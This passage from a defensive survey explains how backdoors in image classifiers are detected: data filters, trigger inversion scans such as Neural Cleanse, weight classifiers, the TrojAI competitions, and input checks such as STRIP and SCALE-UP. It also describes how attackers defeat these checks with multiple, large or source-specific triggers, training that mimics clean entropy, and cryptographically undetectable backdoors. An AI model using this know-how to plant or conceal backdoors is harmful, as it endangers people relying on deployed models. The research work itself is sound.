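Attackers who know which filter a defender uses have designed poisoned data that violates the assumption the filter relies on. These filters have also struggled to detect poisoned data when the trigger is an ordinary object that people wear, even when the attacker did not try to evade them.

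Khaddaj and colleagues also describe filters that assume poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. This assumption is reasonable when the poisoned examples are mislabeled, but clean-label poisoning can violate it. Other methods guarantee that attacks below a certain size will fail, but they assume a model can do well using only features that appear in many pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because rare features matter for accuracy on real data.

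They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes the model's output more than adding one with any other feature. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

The researchers used the outputs of 100,000 models trained on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training picture affects a model's output on every other one. Poisoned pictures strongly reinforce one another, so the filter searches for the group whose pictures affect one another most. An exact search would take too long, so they ran an approximate search many times from random starting points and scored each picture by how often it ended up in the chosen group.

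After the filter removed the top-scoring 10 or 20 per cent of pictures, new models classified more than 83 per cent of triggered pictures correctly in all eight experiments. In the experiment where spectral signatures had reached only 31.0 per cent, this filter reached 85.1 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in an experiment where 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Half of the dataset still contained so many triggered pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of half solved the problem, but a defender who did not know the poison rate would not know to do this. The method also requires training 100,000 models, which makes it impractical for large datasets.

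Khaddaj and colleagues' argument limits what a filter can guarantee, but filtering can still help. A developer who finds 798 copies of one cake can reasonably delete most of them without knowing how they got there. Deciding what to delete is harder when the strong feature is useful, like a zebra's stripes, so somebody has to judge the flagged pictures by eye.

### Filters from 2026

Newer filters try to account for the natural variety within a class, which hides poisoned pictures from simpler methods. *SCR* (2026), by Yang, Huang and colleagues, starts with about 30 trusted pictures per class. For each suspect picture, the filter finds the weighted average of the trusted feature vectors that is closest to the picture's own feature vector, then subtracts that average from it. An unusual but clean picture of a cat should be fairly close to some mixture of other cat pictures, so little is left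 after the subtraction, while the effect of the trigger remains in a poisoned picture.

A large remainder can also mean that the trusted pictures were not varied enough, so the filter checks whether many pictures in a class have remainders pointing in the same direction, as they would if they shared a trigger. It examines individual pictures only in classes where this common shift is far larger than usual, and it uses the trusted pictures to set the threshold.

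On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the average true positive rate was above 99.5 per cent and the average false positive rate was below 2 per cent. The tests covered twelve attacks, but three of the four clean-label attacks were included only on CIFAR-10 because they did not work well enough on the other two datasets. After filtering and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1 per cent on each dataset.

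These results are much better than those of the 2018 filters in the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, but they depend on two conditions. The first is that the attacker has a single target label, as Yang and colleagues assume. If an attacker targeted many classes at once, perhaps none would stand out. The second is a supply of trusted pictures, which must grow with the number of classes. At thirty per class, CIFAR-10 needs 300, while Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, needs 6,000.

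Lin and colleagues designed the filter in *RPP* for datasets with classes of uneven size, so it doesn't compare pictures within a class. It adds random noise to a picture several times, records the largest change in any label's probability each time, and averages these changes. Noise might lower a clean picture's probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of 0.30. A trigger that a model has learned well usually survives mild noise, so the probability of the target label might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97. The filter flags pictures whose average change is unusually small.

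Lin and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of clean pictures. For a false positive rate of 5 per cent, they place it so that roughly 5 per cent of those pictures fall below it. This gives a probabilistic limit on false alarms, provided the clean pictures come from the same source as the rest. The paper also derives a condition under which the filter is certain to detect a poisoned picture. Neither result covers attacks with several triggers or several target labels, and the method works only if the first model has learned the backdoor.

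*Two Sides of the Same Coin* uses that last requirement by strengthening the backdoor. It trains a model on all the data and selects the half with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poisoned pictures. It then trains the model to misclassify the other half. The model loses much of its accuracy on clean pictures but keeps the backdoor, so low loss becomes a better sign of poison than after ordinary training. The defender uses this model only to find poisoned pictures, then trains a new one on the remaining pictures.

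## Searching a trained model for a hidden trigger

Someone who has only a finished model cannot filter its training data but can scan the model itself. Many scans use trigger inversion, which is a search for a pattern that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. Others compare the model's weights with those of many other models.

### The smallest pattern for each label

The standard example of trigger inversion is *Neural Cleanse*, from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor lets a small change to any picture produce the target label. To make an ordinary model call every picture a speed limit sign, you would have to change a large part of each one. If the model has a sticky-note backdoor, changing the few pixels under the note is enough. The smallest change that gives every picture the target label can be no larger than the trigger, so that label should stand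 out from the rest by how little change it needs.

The defender needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. For each label t, the scan looks for the mask m and pattern d that make this total as small as possible:

Σ L(F(x′), t) + λ · |m|

x′ is the clean picture x with the pattern applied, and F and L are again the model and the loss. The mask's size, |m|, is the sum of its values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. The first term falls as more pictures receive label t, and the second rises as the pattern grows. The search may return a pattern that covers half the picture if λ is too low, while too high a λ shrinks the pattern until it no longer works. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern changes the model's answer on more than 99 per cent of the clean pictures.

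The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step, the scan calculates how a slight change to each value in the mask and pattern would affect the total, then moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers it.

After a search for every label, the defender has one mask size per label and needs to decide whether any is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse compares each size with the median. It also takes the median of the distances from that median, known as the median absolute deviation, as a measure of how much the sizes normally vary. A label's score is

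distance from the median / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The constant 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. The scan flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose score is above 2.

Suppose a model has ten labels, with mask sizes of 50, 52, 48, 55, 47, 51, 49, 53, 50 and 12. The median is 50 and the median absolute deviation is 2. The last label is 38 below the median, so it scores 38 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 12.8, and the scan flags it. If the scan used the mean and standard deviation instead, the same label would score less than 3, because its small mask lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

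The threshold of 2 can also be too low. If the last mask had a size of 44, its score would be 2.02 and the scan would flag it, although it would be only 12 per cent smaller than the median. A clean model could easily have a label with a mask that much smaller than the median.

### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues trained four backdoored models. One read digits, one recognised German traffic signs and two recognised faces. The trigger was a white square in the corner that covered about 1 per cent of the picture. They also scanned two face recognition models from other researchers, who had designed larger triggers to excite particular neurons. Every backdoored model had a label with a score above 3, and no label in the clean versions scored above 2.

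The scan was less precise about which label the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Wang and colleagues consider the extra labels a useful warning, because it is unusually easy to alter a picture so that the model assigns it one of them. That is reasonable for somebody deciding whether to use the model, but the extra labels are little help to an investigator who wants to know whom the attacker meant to impersonate.

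The search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may look quite different from the attacker's trigger. For the white squares, it recovered a pattern in the right place with roughly the right shape. On traffic signs, the recovered mask for a 16-pixel trigger had a size of 14.7. On one set of faces, the mask for a 576-pixel square had a size of 171. The triggers designed to excite particular neurons covered about 3,500 pixels each, but their recovered masks had sizes of only 311 and 574 and were in different places from the triggers.

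Recovered patterns can be hard for people to interpret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make them clearer with an image generator. In a survey of 100 people, each choosing from eight possible triggers, 92 per cent recognised a recovered clownfish patch, 82 per cent a smiley face and 45 per cent a green star. For a strawberry, the figure was 17 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

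Scanning time grows with the number of labels. Scanning the model with 1,283 faces took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. A faster version ranks the labels after a few steps of the search and completes it only for the 100 most suspicious, plus 100 random ones for comparison. It found the same backdoor in 1.3 hours and wrongly flagged nine labels instead of 23. For the largest models in the study, a full scan of every label could take 17 days.

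### Large, multiple and source-specific triggers

A larger trigger is harder to find this way because the mask for the target label grows until it resembles the masks for the other labels. On traffic signs, the search no longer detected a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture, about 19 per cent of the area. The limit was 18 per cent for digits and 39 per cent for the model with 1,283 faces. A person would notice a white square of that size at once, so the limit matters more for triggers that cover the whole picture without looking odd, such as a photo filter.

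An attacker can also plant backdoors for several labels, each with its own trigger. If half of the ten labels in the worked example had masks of size 12, the median would fall midway between the two groups and no label would score above 1. In practice, Neural Cleanse had great difficulty finding an outlier at a smaller proportion, once more than eight of the 43 traffic sign labels had backdoors. Its searches still recovered the right triggers, so a defender who looked at the patterns might have noticed the backdoors despite the low scores.

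Source-specific triggers work only on pictures from particular classes. A patch might make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that moves pictures from every class to the target label. That pattern has to be large enough to change the other signs too, and its size makes the target label look normal.

The remedy is to search each pair of source and target labels separately. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one backdoor in a digit model. For 43 traffic signs, it means 1,806 searches instead of 43. For 1,283 faces, it means more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing groups of labels together could greatly reduce the computation, but they left this for later work.

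Varied triggers are difficult to find because earlier methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, as Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). No single mask and pattern can describe a change of artistic style, because the new pixels depend on the old ones. Neural Cleanse has also struggled with objects that people wear. The 2022 paper's method, FeatureRE, searches the model's internal features as well as the pixels. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93 per cent, in tests that included simple patches and subtle warping.

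### Searching through the neurons

Another scanner, ABS ("artificial brain stimulation"), first looks for neurons inside the model that switch its answer to a particular label when their values are raised. It then searches for a pattern in the picture that activates those neurons. They are likely to resemble the trigger neurons in the BadNets road-sign model.

The extra step gives the search a more definite goal than the label alone, but Reese and colleagues note that methods of this type can require a lot of computation on models with many neurons. ABS also checks pairs of labels, so it can find source-specific triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. It looks for photo filters by replacing the mask with a simple formula that changes the colours of the whole picture.

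*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared these scanners on five kinds of trigger. The test set for each kind had 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the share of models that each scanner classified correctly.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS for patches | ABS for filters | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 88% | 93% | 80% | 98% |
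| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 83% | 58% | 90% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 55% | 68% | 90% | 93% |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 45% | 58% | 60% | 88% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 65% | 65% | 55% | 95% |

With 40 models in each test, the difference between 88 and 93 per cent is only two models, so it means little. The larger differences are more informative. Neural Cleanse was useful for the patch it was designed to find but close to guessing on most of the others. The filter version of ABS worked well on Nashville, which mainly changes one colour channel, but not on Toaster, which the ABS formula fits poorly.

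A defender who doesn't know what to look for could run every version and reject the model if any finds a trigger. Scanners commonly work this way, according to Cheng and colleagues, but it helps only if one of the versions suits the attack. Each extra version also takes time and raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Building a scanner from a caught attack

BEAGLE, the method in the last column, borrows from the way security analysts study malicious software. It takes a few pictures that have already triggered a backdoor in some model and uses them to build a scanner for other models.

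The method separates each picture into a clean image and a trigger. It starts with a rough guess at both and improves them in turn, using an image generator to keep the clean version realistic. It then groups similar triggers and describes what each group has in common, such as the range of patch sizes or the way the colours change. Those descriptions set the limits for a new trigger search.

This works better than reusing the recovered triggers directly. When Cheng and colleagues pasted those triggers onto pictures and tested other models with them, they identified only 60 per cent of the models correctly when the triggers were ordinary patches. Another attacker will probably have chosen a different colour, shape or position, so a useful scanner has to detect the type of trigger rather than one particular example.

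The BEAGLE scores in the table come from scanners built with ten triggered pictures per attack and tested on models that were not used to build them. The comparison still gives BEAGLE an advantage, because Neural Cleanse and ABS had no such pictures. BEAGLE also needs somebody to have caught an attack and saved the pictures. There is no publicly confirmed case of a visible trigger backdoor in a deployed system, so a defender today would have to build the scanner from laboratory attacks, which may differ from what a real attacker would do.

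### Classifiers trained on many models

A defender can also collect many clean and backdoored models, summarise each as a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The numbers might include the average and spread of the weights in each layer, or the model's responses to a standard set of inputs. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, feeding the same patterns to every network they tested.

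One test uses only the weights of the final layer, where each label has its own row. A backdoored model has to assign the target label to pictures of every class once they carry the trigger, so that label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The test adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. It needs no pictures, but the normal variation between rows depends on the network design and the dataset, so a collection of known models helps to set the threshold.

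Weight analysis is fast once the classifier is trained, because it doesn't need a separate search for every label. The main difficulty is collecting enough models to train the classifier. In one system that combined trigger inversion with a classifier, accuracy rose by about 10 per cent each time the number of training models increased tenfold. A company with one downloaded model and no similar ones for comparison would find weight analysis hard to use.

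The result of weight analysis is also harder to act on, because a weight classifier gives only a probability, while trigger inversion produces a pattern that the defender can paste onto pictures to confirm that it changes the model's answers. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and became much less effective on large, complex ones, where a backdoor changes too little of the model to stand out. They suggest using it for a quick first check and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious models.

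Some methods also work when the defender has only the suspect model. One of the more successful ones trains several "student" models to imitate it, then compares the sizes of their weights with the original's. If the original has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it in a way that a statistical test can detect.

### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of model scans was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2020 and 2024, its organisers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for a series of competitions. The early rounds used image classifiers that recognised artificial traffic signs on real street backgrounds. Later rounds added object detectors, which mark and name several objects in one picture, then language models and other systems.

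Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. NIST ran the programs offline on models withheld from the teams, so that nobody could inspect the models by hand. The triggers included coloured polygons and photo filters. Some polygons worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To help the models learn these conditions, the organisers also trained them on polygons that should have no effect.

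The table gives the best trigger inversion results in the image rounds. The score is the chance that a program rates a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Round | Task | Best trigger inversion score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 91% |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 91% |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 92% |
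| February 2021 | Image classification | 93% |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 96% |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 86% |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 93% |

The organisers tried to make each round harder than the last, so detection probably improved somewhat even though scores stayed fairly level. Trigger inversion was not always the best approach. In September 2022, 19 programs from another team averaged 96 per cent.

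These are good results, but the teams knew much more than an ordinary defender would. Before each early round, the organisers described the kinds of trigger, their range of sizes and where they might appear, according to Cheng and colleagues. In each of the first four rounds, the organisers also released about 1,000 sample models labelled clean or backdoored. Later rounds offered fewer samples, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored model.

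The object detection rounds show how much a good assumption about the trigger can help a scanner. In August 2022, programs had ten minutes to scan each model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising labels and regions. It also searched only for polygons, the shape of the organisers' patches. On 594 models from the two object detection rounds, it averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from image classification. It might have had more trouble finding a trigger of another shape.

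Some programs also learned details specific to one round. Those written for August 2020 did poorly on the models from February 2021. One team's later programs did better, and some of its February 2021 entries still worked well on the August 2020 models. But programs often scored better on the sample models than on the hidden ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the samples.

An analysis of the September 2022 round found that patches were harder to detect than photo filters. Accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20 per cent when none of their triggers was a filter. Neural Cleanse had the opposite results in the BEAGLE test, probably because it had no way to represent a filter, while TrojAI teams expected filters and had written programs to find them. Accuracy was also lower for models with fewer than 15 classes (76 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the rest). This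 fits the limits of outlier tests, which have less to compare when there are few labels.

In routine screening, as with data filters, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones, because backdoored models are surely much rarer on a public website than in TrojAI. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, a scan that correctly classified 91 per cent of both backdoored and clean models would flag about nine backdoored models and 89 clean ones.

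In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach to detection, especially for larger models. They also found that combining programs from different teams worked better than combining programs from one team. But they describe overfitting as a constant problem and say that methods for one kind of system often failed on another. The newest scanner they describe in detail, BAIT, is for language models.

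Research since then has still mostly tested defences under conditions unlike ordinary use. In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73 per cent of defence papers had tested on the ten-class MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Papers almost never reported running time or memory. These omissions matter for a scan that searches every label, because a method that takes minutes on ten classes could take days on a thousand.

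### False alarms from clean models

A natural backdoor can cause a scan to flag a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, if a model has learned to use grass to recognize cows, a scan could find a green patch that makes the model classify other animals as cows. Adversarial patterns cause the same problem. In object detection, a patch found in a clean model can change more than half of the model's answers, while the patch recovered from a backdoored model sometimes changes only 50 to 70 per cent.

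Ex-Ray, another method from the TrojAI programme, checks whether a recovered pattern is natural. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model read stop signs as speed limits. Ex-Ray compares clean pictures of both signs and finds the smallest set of internal neurons whose values, when swapped between the pictures, also swap the labels. It then does the same for stop signs with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the patch probably just imitates a speed limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as a false alarm. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and that of ABS by 17 to 41 per cent.

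A backdoor could still pass the check if its trigger resembled the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about data filters applies here too, because a model need not contain any evidence of whether a strong feature came from an attacker. An attacker could also discover and use a natural backdoor, so someone deciding whether to trust a model may want to know about natural backdoors as well as planted ones.

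False alarms may be more common outside the competitions. The TrojAI organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, partly so that scanners would not flag ordinary errors as backdoors. Models that people download may not have been trained this way.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient scan can find. The proof has little direct bearing on visible patches because it concerns backdoors built with cryptographic methods. A model that learns a fixed patch from poisoned data often has a measurable shortcut, as the experiments with Neural Cleanse and TrojAI show.

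The theorem rules out a scan that could certify any model as free of backdoors. Researchers in the TrojAI programme also showed that an attacker who controls training can make a backdoor much harder for searches like Neural Cleanse to find, without using any cryptography. If a scan for patches finds nothing, this is fairly good evidence against a simple poisoned-data attack, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor planted by someone who controlled training.

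## Checking inputs while the model is in use

Input checks can help a defender who knows nothing about the model's training. Most of them rely on the fact that a trigger that works on any picture has to outweigh everything else in it. The defender can therefore alter the picture and see whether this affects the model's answer in the usual way.

### Blending the input with other pictures

If you overlay a picture of a ship on a picture of a cat, an ordinary classifier becomes unsure what it is looking at. If the cat picture carries a trigger that the model has learned well, the model keeps giving the target label with high confidence. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a check with four steps:

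1. Make N copies of the input and blend each with a different clean picture, chosen at random from a set the defender holds.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives each label.
3. Calculate the entropy of each copy's probabilities, and average the results.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The average is

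H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ)

where yₙᵢ is the probability of label i for copy n. A copy scores 0 if the model is certain of one label, 1 if it is evenly split between two, and 3.3 if it is evenly split among ten. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies get different labels. A model that confidently gave every copy a different label would also score close to 0. This may be why STRIP did worst on handwritten digits, where clean inputs averaged only about 0.2, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10.

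To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for clean pictures, fits a bell curve to the results and picks the value with, say, 1 per cent of the curve below it. On CIFAR-10, with one small trigger, clean pictures had an average H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the 1 per cent threshold at 0.28.

Gao and colleagues used 100 copies per input and tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures at a time. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, STRIP detected every triggered picture on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and missed 1.85 per cent of digits with a white square. It also detected a faint Hello Kitty cartoon laid over the whole picture, a trigger far larger than those Neural Cleanse can find. On traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

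STRIP is much weaker when the attacker's chosen answer depends on the picture as well as the trigger. Gao and colleagues concluded that it was not effective against source-specific triggers. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, tested it on a backdoor from the BadNets experiments that makes the model label every triggered digit as one higher. STRIP rated a random triggered digit as more suspicious than a random clean one only 45.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Blending a triggered 3 with other digits makes the 3 harder for the model to recognise, so it answers 4 less consistently. STRIP has also been less reliable when the trigger is an object that someone wears.

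A dishonest trainer who knows about STRIP can train the model so that triggered inputs have the same entropy as clean ones. When Gao and colleagues tested this, the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3.0, close to the maximum for ten labels. A defender would notice this rise when measuring clean inputs to set the threshold.

### Finding the decisive region

A patch trigger covers a small part of the picture, so a check can look for the part that determines the model's label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) first computes a heat map of the regions that most influenced the label. It then subtracts heat maps for other plausible labels to remove ordinary objects, such as the face behind a trigger.

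SentiNet then cuts out the remaining region and pastes it onto 100 clean pictures. If the region contains a trigger, the model should give most of them the same label as the suspect input. A large harmless region might have the same effect by covering the objects underneath, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape onto the clean pictures. If the model remains confident despite the noise, the region was not hiding much, and its contents probably caused the change in labels.

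SentiNet caught 99.2 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of clean pictures on a face recognition model whose trigger was designed to activate particular neurons. It did worse on a BadNets road-sign model with a yellow flower as the trigger, catching 85.0 per cent and wrongly flagging 13.1 per cent. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heat maps, which probably included parts of the sign around the flower. The check would also be slow for a car, taking an estimated 2.5 seconds, most of it spent dividing the picture into regions.

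SentiNet tests only how a region of an image affects the model's output, so it can also catch adversarial patches on models that have no backdoor. This is useful for someone who wants to stop both kinds of attack, but it means an alarm does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses a similar heat map but repairs the picture instead of flagging it. It cuts out the most influential region, fills the hole with an image generator and gives the repaired picture to the model. The generator learns from clean, unlabelled pictures, which are easy to collect. It trains against two other networks that distinguish real pictures from repaired ones, one using the whole picture and the other using the filled region. Leaving the hole unfilled can reduce accuracy by up to 10 per cent.

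The system repairs every input, whether or not it contains a trigger. On German traffic signs with a digitally added Post-it note, the attack success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the model classified 96.6 per cent of the repaired signs correctly. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 96.8 to 95.1 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes "no loss of performance" for repaired inputs. A clean sign has no trigger to remove, so the system cuts out part of the sign.

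Large triggers also leave the generator more of the picture to fill in. When the note covered a quarter of the picture, the attack succeeded only 1.9 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the repaired signs dropped to 80.6 per cent. For a source-specific trigger on faces, the repair reduced the attack's success rate from 98.0 to 15.2 per cent. The process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, within the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues cite as acceptable for a self-driving car.

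Both methods need the model's weights to draw the heat map. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's black-box method doesn't need the weights, but it has to call the model once for every region it paints over.

### Flipping and shrinking the picture

A defender may be able to disable a fixed patch without finding it. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained models on CIFAR-10 with a three-pixel-wide black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test pictures cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. Making the grey pixels darker also weakened the attack, while making them brighter had little effect.

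The researchers therefore proposed changing every picture before the model sees it. One version flips the picture left to right. Another shrinks it by four pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side to restore the original size. Neither needs clean pictures, access to the weights or any extra model calls.

The table gives results for a ResNet. For the last column, the attacker also randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned pictures during training.

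| Change to each input | Clean accuracy | Success of a fixed patch | Success after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | 93.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrink and pad | 91.4% | 1.5% | 100% |

Varied training defeats the defence because the model has to learn to recognise the square in many places and sizes, so it still responds to the square when the picture is flipped or shrunk. If the square always appeared in the same place, the model could instead fit the training data with a rule about those particular pixels. Developers often flip and crop training pictures to improve accuracy, so some poisoned datasets might produce this kind of backdoor even if the attacker did not plan it.

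A trigger meant for cameras must also work at different positions and sizes, since both change with the viewpoint. Li and colleagues photographed a few printed pictures from near and far. The fixed patch failed, but the patch that was varied during training worked in every photo. Flipping and shrinking images is therefore more useful against digital patches than against triggers meant for cameras.

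Flipping also did nothing against a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, which still succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. It can change the meaning of a picture too, for instance by turning a "keep left" sign into "keep right".

### Brightening and corrupting the picture

The finding that brighter triggers still work led to another check. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value in the input by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with a cap at full brightness. A photograph soon washes out, and the model's answer usually changes. A white square stays white, so the model tends to keep giving the target label. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

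score = (copies with the original label) / (number of copies)

If four of the five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, and running the copies together made predictions about 5 per cent slower. With five copies there are only six possible scores, so the defender has few thresholds to choose from. Brightening also changes the predicted label more often for some classes than for others. A second version corrects for this using clean pictures from each class (100 per class in the tests), but it improved the results only slightly.

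The table compares three checks on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the chance that a check rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Check | Fixed patch | Patch with varied training | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 98.9% | 97.1% | 47.5% |
| Shrink and pad | 95.1% | 63.1% | 53.1% |
| SCALE-UP, no clean pictures | 97.1% | 96.9% | 91.8% |

For patches, SCALE-UP is no more accurate than the older STRIP, though it needs less access and fewer model calls. It is more accurate for triggers that spread across the whole picture. Guo and colleagues also tested a dishonest trainer who taught the model to label triggered pictures correctly when they were brightened. This reduced SCALE-UP's figure to 46.7 per cent, but it also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise often stopped it.

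*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a check called TeCo. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to an input at five levels of severity. For each kind, it raises the severity until the model's label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The input's score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels.

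A clean picture's label tends to change at about the same level for most corruptions. If it changed at level 3 for eight of them and level 4 for seven, the score would be 0.5. A triggered picture tends to keep its label under corruptions that leave the trigger intact and lose it quickly under those that damage the trigger. If its levels were eight 6s and seven 1s, the score would be 2.5.

Liu and colleagues report that TeCo ranked inputs about 10 per cent better than earlier checks across seven attacks and five datasets, and that its results varied much less between types of trigger. Like SCALE-UP, it can score an input without any clean pictures. But the defender still has to choose a threshold, and without clean pictures cannot tell how many false alarms a given threshold will cause.

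### Thirty clean pictures

A few clean pictures can make a label-only check more flexible, and Fu and colleagues use 30. They copy the centre of the suspect input onto each clean picture, copy the centre of each clean picture onto the input, and add random noise to the input. They try 16 sizes of centre and 16 strengths of noise, and for each size and strength they count how often the model keeps or changes its answer. They then compare these counts with those for the clean pictures.

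This check takes 1,440 model calls per input, far more than the other checks, but it works on some backdoors that STRIP misses. For the backdoor that raises every digit by one, it caught all the triggered digits with a false positive rate of 7.6 per cent. For a white square on German traffic signs, it caught 98.1 per cent of the triggered pictures with a false positive rate of 2.95 per cent. The researchers used another 100 clean pictures to choose thresholds, so the check needs about 130 clean pictures in total. On a digit model with no backdoor, false alarms reduced accuracy from 98.95 to 95.86 per cent.

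### Dropping and shuffling tiles

Vision transformers allow a different test because they divide each picture into tiles. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), who are not the Februus team, removed tiles at random in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half the picture missing, while the success rate of patch triggers fell sharply. In other networks, removing parts of the picture reduced clean accuracy and often left the backdoor working.

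Shuffling the tiles had the opposite effect for triggers that spread over the whole picture. Accuracy on clean images collapsed, but the attack still worked, probably because shuffling makes an object such as a dog hard to recognize but leaves the faint trigger pattern in each tile.

The check applies each alteration to the picture several times and counts how often the label changes. An unusually high count after dropping tiles suggests a patch, and an unusually low count after shuffling suggests a trigger spread over the picture. A defender who does not know which kind of trigger to expect can run both tests. Dropping tiles is less convenient on more varied pictures, because clean accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet.

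### Access and cost

The table lists what each check needs. The number of extra model calls matters because a service pays for them on every input, and nearly all inputs are clean.

| Check | Access to the model | Clean pictures | Extra model calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | A varied set | 10 to 100 |
| SentiNet | Weights | 100, plus some to set the threshold | At least 200 |
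| Februus | Weights | Many, without labels | 1, plus the image generator |
| Flip, or shrink and pad | None beyond ordinary use | None | None |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or some from each class | 5 |
| TeCo | Labels | None for the score | Up to 75 |
| Fu and colleagues | Labels | About 130 | 1,440 |
| Dropping or shuffling tiles | Labels from a vision transformer | Some to set the threshold | One per trial |

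The calls can often run at the same time, so a check with ten extra calls need not take ten times as long. It still uses about ten times as much computation, which would be expensive for a service that classifies millions of pictures a day.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Most of these tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures. If a check catches 95 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, 95 per cent of its alarms in such a test are correct. In real use, triggered inputs would be far rarer, so a smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

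Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 10 of which have a trigger. The same check catches 9 or 10 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 999,990, which is about 50,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 5,000 is correct. The table shows the same calculation with published rates.

| Check and test | Caught | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
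| Fu and colleagues, white square on traffic signs | 98.1% | 2.95% | About 10 | 29,500 |
| SentiNet, flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% | 8 or 9 | 131,000 |

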